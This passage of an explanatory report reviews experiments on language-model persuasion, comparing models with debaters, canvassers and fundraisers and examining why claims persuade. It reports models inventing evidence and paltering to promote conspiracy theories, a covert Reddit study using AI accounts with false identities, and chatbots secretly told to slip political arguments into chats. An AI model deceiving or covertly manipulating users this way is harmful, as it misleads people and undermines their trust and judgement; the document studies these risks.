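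Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the experiments by Salvi's and Liu's teams with five other studies, for a total of 17,422 participants. On average, models and humans were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

The results behind that average vary widely, and Hölbling and colleagues calculated that about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When they analysed the model, the topic and the format together, language models appeared to do better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But they had only 12 results, and they warn that an analysis with so many factors may be fitting noise. They also stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and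 five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. "Rough parity" is therefore a fair summary of the early literature, but it is weak evidence about later models.

### Debaters and canvassers against newer models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy. Participants answered three questions about one position on scales from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner, and then answered the questions again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

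The partner was either a human persuader or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4.20, and the researchers didn't reveal which. They told the models to persuade mainly by supplying information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research. Participants in the control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic.

The researchers recruited their least experienced persuaders from Prolific, the website where they also found the participants. They recruited a more capable group through a four-round online persuasion tournament, where the only feedback persuaders got was whether they had reached the next round. The elite debaters came from world championship debating, and each had held about five practice conversations with real participants. Experts could research their issues in advance and compete for £1,000 cash bonuses.

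The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm. Half had held roughly 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead, earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

The models beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
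| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The human canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, a respectable result for 15 minutes of typing. But the models moved people by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, and in the third they beat the canvassers by a margin that was unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

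A group's average could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much persuaders differed within each group. The differences were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and no individual persuader outperformed the AI. The evidence about individuals is weaker than the evidence about groups, because each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely. But if great persuaders were common among world-class debaters, the group should have done better.

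In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This is evidence against the idea that the AI did better because the humans relied on facts instead of storytelling and listening, which people may be better at.

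The experiment's rules probably held the humans back somewhat. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers could respond faster. The contest also took place entirely in writing, whereas canvassers are used to persuading people in person, and earlier field experiments found that their long conversations could durably change political attitudes. People may be more persuasive when they can be heard or seen. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this advantage would be small. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and skilled listening over video added nothing. But none of those studies compared a canvasser at the door with a language model.

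A more serious limit is that the persuaders and participants were strangers. Joan's brother knows what she is afraid of, and she has learned over decades when to believe him. Neither the debaters nor the models had these advantages. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and a doctor who writes to a patient also starts with trust that a stranger lacks. So the experiments don't show that a chatbot would be better than the brother at convincing Joan to move their father.

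The results also don't cover every kind of expert. The researchers say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better. Experienced salespeople on commission have had years of feedback about which approaches work, while competitive debaters mainly learn to impress judges. The participants had also chosen to take part and earned about £12 an hour. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but people who would never sign up for a study, or who would leave after two messages, might respond differently.

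### Coaching the debaters

The elite debaters had practised for their first contest without finding out how persuasive they were. To test whether feedback would help, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters a coaching tool in the second experiment. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at important moments in their conversations.

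The coached debaters still lost to the AI, by 4.1 points. Without coaching, the AI's lead was 4.6 points in the table above, but 6.0 points in a different version of the analysis, which compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Coaching may therefore have narrowed the lead by anything from half a point to two points. Some of that could be chance, since the coached and uncoached conversations belonged to different experiments.

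The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI when researchers slowed it to human speed and limited it to messages of human length. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes at least partly from its speed and longer messages, but a campaign trying to win would have no reason to impose those limits.

The result rules out an easy way for humans to catch up, since these were talented and motivated people who could study their opponent's tactics. It doesn't prove that humans have reached their limit, because a few hours with a coaching tool is far less practice than a career spent learning to persuade people by text.

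### Asking people for money

A conversation that changes someone's survey answers may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to act. If that is right, AI's lead on the policy questions might not predict whether AI or humans would be better at raising money or collecting signatures.

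Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested this with donations to Save the Children. They chose the charity to suit the human persuaders, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after a conversation of about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

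Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, which the paper describes as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

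Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, which suggests that some were expressing a general feeling of having been convinced. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep a natural advantage over AI wherever persuasion requires warmth.

A pound is very little to risk, though, and people may give away a bonus they have just received more easily than money from their own bank account. Hackenburg and colleagues say the result may not apply to large or recurring donations, or to votes. What the machine is asked to do also matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people deciding how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give away preferred an AI adviser to a human one, but neither adviser changed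 how much they gave.

Language models have a much smaller lead over humans in written appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three and humans wrote the other three, and readers didn't know which were which. Each reader had a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities.

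In the first of two experiments, with 658 readers, the human writers were 16 students with academic training in behavioural science. The model's average post attracted 14.2% of a reader's bonus, and the average human post 12.7%. For the second experiment, with 642 readers, the researchers recruited 164 ordinary Americans as writers, offered an extra $10 to those who wrote the ten most successful posts, and asked the writers to aim some of their appeals at people like themselves. This time the model's posts attracted 13.3% and the human posts 10.5%.

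Both differences are statistically significant, but they amount to less than a third of a cent per post. Six appeals were competing for the same ten cents, so the experiments are better evidence of which posts people favoured than of how much more a charity would raise by switching to a model. Caffier and colleagues did not test professional fundraisers. The comparison is realistic for the many small charities that rely on volunteers and office staff to write their posts, but a charity that employs a good copywriter can't conclude much from it.

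Conversation could explain part of the gap between a fraction of a cent and 14.7 pence, since a model in conversation can answer the particular doubt that keeps someone from giving. But the two projects also used different models, charities, human opponents and sums of money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversation.

### What remained after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. From the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, between five and ten months after their conversations:

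| Persuader | Shift immediately after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remainder was small but statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The humans' remaining effect was not distinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 1.9), but it may not have vanished completely, because a shift of a point or so could be too small for a study of this size to detect. The AI's lead over the humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5.

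The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. However, participants who had talked to a human were as likely to return as those who had talked to an AI, and the lead remained when the researchers adjusted for who didn't return.

The follow-up helps address two doubts about the original experiments. Participants might have changed their answers only to please the researchers or finish the survey sooner, but then they would have had little reason to remember and repeat those answers half a year later. The models might also have overwhelmed people with long, fast messages that they had no time to question. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, so the AI's effect should then have faded faster than the humans' did, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect.

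The lead in donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave. This hardly matters to a charity that wants a single gift, but one looking for regular donors would have to ask again.

The effect might grow over repeated conversations, or people might learn to discount the model's arguments, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the effect of individual conversations lasted, and leave this question to future research. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that people's views changed little when an assistant slipped arguments about a universal basic income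 into their ordinary chats over that period.

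## Why do their arguments work, and does it matter whether they are true?

The leading explanation for AI's advantage in persuasion is that a model can put more facts, or what look like facts, into a conversation than a person has time to type. Researchers count these as fact-checkable claims, which are statements that can be checked against evidence, whether or not they are true, such as "the home has two nurses on duty at night" but not "your father deserves better." Experiments support this explanation fairly well but don't show why more claims change people's minds. False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones.

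### Slowing the AI down

The best test comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who brought the coached debaters back for a second contest. In the first, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI answered in under a second with 294 words. So the researchers added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before replying and aimed for about 51 words.

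The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day. If messages had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, for example, the next target would have been (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The final average was 55 words, though individual messages could be much longer or shorter.

Multiplying the average number of turns by the average length of a message gives a rough idea of how much each persuader wrote:

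| Persuader | Turns | Words per message | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 6.5 | 294 | about 1,910 | about 37 |
| Slowed AI | 6.4 | 55 | about 350 | about 12 |
| Coached debaters | 4.7 | 59 | about 280 | 4 to 5 |

The unrestricted AI wrote almost seven times as much as a coached debater. Slowing it down made it 4.2 points less persuasive (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), which erased its lead and left a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6) between it and the coached debaters. People stayed in the slow conversations for as many turns as in the fast ones, so quitting early doesn't explain the drop.

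People's ratings of the AI also changed as the explanation predicts. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human-like.

But the researchers changed speed and length together, and the number of claims fell as a result. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections, so the delay alone might have made the AI's arguments less persuasive. The debaters' figure in the last column of the table follows from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters, yet it was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters made up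 for having fewer facts in some other way, or perhaps claims are less persuasive when a model has to fit them into 55 words.

### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims a group made accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 to 10 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no statistically detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs.

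Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, but this correlation doesn't establish that the claims caused the persuasion. Nobody randomly assigned how many claims debaters made, and groups that make more claims usually differ in other ways too. The researchers checked two of these differences, length and wording. When they analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. They checked wording because Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's lead in the quiz experiment to language that expresses strong conviction. In the newer experiments, the AI used less of that language than the humans did, and adjusting for it didn't reduce the AI's lead.

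Even if the claims are what persuades people, they could do so in at least three ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between them. Suppose a model gives Joan twenty facts in favour of the care home. Each fact might persuade her a little. Or nineteen might have no effect while one, about staffing at night, answers the worry that was holding her back. A model that lists twenty facts is more likely to address that worry than a brother who lists four. Or Joan might not weigh any of the facts, and assume that a case with so many behind it must be strong. In that case, twenty weak facts would work as well as twenty good ones.

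*Just the Facts* (2026) gets closer to an answer because it varied what the AI was allowed to say. About 1,300 people discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, which argued against it under one of several sets of instructions. In the standard version, the AI wrote 1,226 words per conversation and made about 26 claims. A concise version wrote 588 words and made about 18 claims, and it still reduced belief. Another version was told to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. It wrote 829 words, more than the concise version, but made only about 7 claims and averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation. Only this version failed to reduce belief.

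So a long message isn't enough to persuade people, at least when the subject is a conspiracy theory. The concise version's success also counts somewhat against the idea that people are merely impressed by the number of claims, but this evidence is weaker because cutting a third of the claims might reduce persuasion by too little for the experiment to detect.

The explanation doesn't seem to extend to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also tended to change their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not tend to produce more action (−0.16).

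### Size, training, instructions and personal details

Before the contests with debaters, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had run a much larger project to find out what makes a model persuasive, published as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person:

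| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

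Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave all the models the same further training. Size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, whose developers train them further in different and mostly secret ways. The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, yet OpenAI's later training made more difference to their persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

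The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift it most. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

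Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the opposite. Their 835 American participants read messages instead of having conversations. A small model trained on persuasive arguments shifted opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model without that training. Further training on data showing which of two arguments had persuaded people better did not increase the effect. The two projects used different methods and formats, so it is too early to say which kind of training generally works best. But neither required a very large model, so a group with a modest budget could probably build a persuasive one.

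The British experiments also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Psychologists have recommended moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and personal experience, but both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Some theories of politics predict the reverse, because they hold that people resist facts that threaten their own side. The result counts against strong versions of those theories, although models may just be worse at canvassing than people.

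The instructions that produced the most claims also tended to persuade people the most, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion across everything the researchers varied, and 75% among commercial models. Newer models may make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the British experiments, though nobody has tested the models side by side.

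Personalisation made little difference, despite how much people worry about it. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Personalisation can help only if different arguments persuade different people, and on these political questions most people seem to have responded to much the same ones.

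Smaller studies have had mixed results. Salvi and colleagues' correction removed the clearest evidence that personal facts had helped GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of Caffier and colleagues' two charity experiments. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse than generic ones, so personalising may hurt a campaign that misjudges its audience.

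These results concern what a model knows about someone before a conversation. During the conversation, the person can raise the doubt that matters most to them, and any model can then answer it. This may be why conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was much smaller than the British study. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also found that, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, a conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting more than a fact sheet did.

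### Accuracy and persuasion

If models persuade by making many claims, it matters how many of those claims are true. In the British experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the persuading models' claims. The checking model rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

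Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. A model set up this way would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average proportion.

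This could mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than facts, or that a model which has to produce a lot of claims starts running out of accurate ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. After they controlled for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims weren't associated with more persuasion. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it hardly tested how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more often.

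In the later contests with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people mostly couldn't tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel that they had learned a lot.

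People who already know something about a subject are better protected against false arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models could argue equally well for true and false answers when people were unsure, but were relatively less successful at arguing for falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. In one of the experiments, human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth, while models did not. Lying well may be harder for people than for models, which would give true claims some advantage in human debate that they lose when a model does the arguing.

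### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Early work on conspiracy theories was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered their particular reasons with evidence, and their belief fell by about 20% and remained lower two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that this also works when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special respect for machines.

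In those studies, the models argued for the side with the better evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models don't. Its 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The study randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments it allowed the model to invent evidence. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

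The table shows how far people's belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and what share of the model's supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory:

| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
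| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory, perhaps because it agreed with something they already found plausible. Debunking was more likely to produce very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

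Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and in many of those it argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard version. This suggests that promoting a false theory is easier with false evidence, which seems to conflict with the British finding that inaccurate claims don't make a model more persuasive. The two findings may be compatible, though, because a model can find plenty of true facts for either side of a political question like immigration or taxation, but presumably few to support the claim that the moon landing was fake.

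Models that argued for conspiracy theories increased belief in them even in the conversations with the most accurate claims. They did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Joan's brother would be paltering if he told her, truthfully, that nobody had ever died after a fall at the home, but didn't mention that it opened last month. Checking each of his statements separately would reveal no errors.

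OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given the same instructions to promote the theory as the models in the table, and the same permission to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore make a capable model that mostly won't follow such instructions, but in early 2026 Anthropic, Google and xAI had released models that would.

Corrections worked well. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told people that the AI might have lied, and a second AI went through the false claims. People ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. But the conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came immediately and the second AI had a full transcript. People misled by a chatbot at home will seldom get a correction that quickly or from a source that has seen the whole conversation.

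People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory lowered the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant.

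### Evidence or its volume

In *Language models are persuasive - and that's a good thing* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that these results are good news about human reason. He points out that models have no magic words and change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Much of the research supports him. Facts were more persuasive than storytelling and moral reframing, personal details hardly mattered, and GPT-4 failed to debunk conspiracy theories when it couldn't use evidence.

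But people can respond to evidence without being able to tell whether it is genuine. A juror who convicts because of a forged letter has reasoned properly from the evidence she had. The experiments fit this description better than the idea that volume alone persuades people. This is only partly reassuring, because the defendant is still convicted on forged evidence, however well the juror reasoned.

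The number of claims still matters because it affects whether anyone can check them. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. Joan could stop to look up any one of them, but she couldn't check them all before the next message arrived. If the model invented some of them, it has manipulated her, even though the conversation would feel the same to her as an honest one.

Stafford expects the problem to correct itself, because people will stop trusting models that lie to them. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did grow warier of Claude, but only after catching it out. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to notice false claims. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, perhaps because using it had made them more cautious, or perhaps because they already differed from people who use it less.

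A warning from someone else can also reduce trust in a model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had been told a model was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. A false warning would presumably work too, so a campaign could use one to turn people against an accurate model.

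## Does the persuasion measured in experiments happen in ordinary life?

The evidence so far suggests that much less persuasion happens in ordinary life than in experiments. Language models are good at changing people's minds in a discussion of the topic, but people seldom start such discussions and mostly ignore a model's attempts to start one. In the best field test to date, eight weeks of arguments inserted into everyday chats shifted opinions by about a tenth as much as one conversation openly devoted to the topic. People who ask a chatbot for political advice may be an exception, because they have already given the topic their attention.

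### Voters in three countries

The strongest evidence that models could sway elections comes from experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the model to be respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the participant's political preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

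*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. The effect on the Massachusetts measure was at least 10 points. A 3-point gain doesn't mean 3% of voters switched sides, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump. But the conversations worked best on people who had opposed the candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

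These experiments tested persuasion about real candidates in real elections, about whom many people had firm opinions, but the participants' situation was less realistic. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). Vargiu and Nai add that in an actual campaign people choose what to pay attention to, hear competing messages, and can ignore any of them.

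### An undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They did not tell the forum's users about the test. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that these accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of arguments from the same forum.

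The researchers dropped the study after a backlash. The forum's members had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was manipulation, because anyone who gave weight to the counsellor's experience was relying on experience that nobody had. The false identities also make the result hard to interpret, since we can't tell how persuasive the arguments would have been without them.

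Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That seems right about propagandists, but the forum is one of the few places online where people ask strangers to disagree with them and then read the replies. The study shows that a model can change minds outside a laboratory when it has willing readers, whom most persuaders would first have to find.

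### Eight weeks of slipped-in arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla report an experiment in which nobody had to talk about politics. They built their own chatbot service and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

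The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The other 1,738 used the ordinary version, and 632 of these also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. All participants could earn $4 a week by holding at least ten conversations on any topic.

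The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it was relevant. Suppose Joan opposes a basic income and asks this chatbot how families pay for a care home. It might answer her question and then add that some people favour a monthly payment to everyone, which would help families with such costs.

The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have settled views on it, and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. Abortion, by contrast, came up in only 0.04% of conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60% of the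 stealth group had seen a mention.

| | Eight weeks of stealth arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gain in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

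The stealth effect is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never saw the arguments, and it is barely distinguishable from zero. On the hypothetical vote, the stealth group gained 1 point, which could easily be chance (−1.6 to 3.7).

The comparison somewhat favours the overt conversation because persuasion fades. People answered the questions minutes after that conversation ended, whereas someone in the stealth group might have seen the last argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall stealth effect but still less than a third of the overt one. This evidence is weaker, because these people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

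### What lack of exposure explains

It would be natural to blame the small effect on the 40% who never saw the arguments. We can check this by estimating the effect on the people who did see them:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This step assumes that the secret instructions affected only the 60% of people who saw a mention of basic income. If so, their average shift must have been larger than the whole group's. The assumption is plausible, since the rest of the service was the same for everyone. But if the instructions also changed the chatbot's other answers in some persuasive way, 0.057 is probably too high.

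Dividing the stealth group's average effect, 0.034, by the share who saw the arguments, 0.60, gives about 0.057, which is still only about a sixth of the 0.36 measured in the overt conversation. If lack of exposure were the full explanation, people who saw the arguments would have moved as far as those in the overt conversation, and the stealth group's average would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22. Lack of exposure could therefore explain the drop from 0.36 to 0.22, but something else must explain the much steeper drop from 0.22 to 0.034.

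Velez and colleagues did a stricter version of this calculation. They counted only people with whom the chatbot had actually argued the side it was assigned, since some mentions of basic income were neutral or hedged. Among those who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136). Even the top of that range is well below 0.36. (Strictly, the figure applies only to people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening, and they may be harder or easier to persuade than others.)

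The rest is probably because two sentences in passing are a weak form of persuasion. This fits the finding that models persuade people mainly by making many claims about the subject, which a brief aside can't do. Repeating the aside didn't seem to help. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the stealth arguments were no more persuasive in the first group. Both averages are small, so this is little evidence of what fifty mentions would do.

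The researchers also checked that the models they used could persuade people. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In a separate experiment with single conversations about basic income, the two models moved people's opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively. Before the main experiment, the researchers also ran a trial on their own service in which they paid people to discuss social media. They secretly told the chatbot to praise social media's effects on mental health in half the cases and to give a balanced account in the rest. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden instructions can therefore change people's views when something leads them to discuss the topic and stay on it.

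Some users noticed the stealth arguments. People in the stealth group were slightly more inclined than users of the ordinary version to describe the service as biased and as trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send detectably fewer messages. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or raise politics more often, as Grok did when it brought up South Africa in chats about baseball, but more users would notice.

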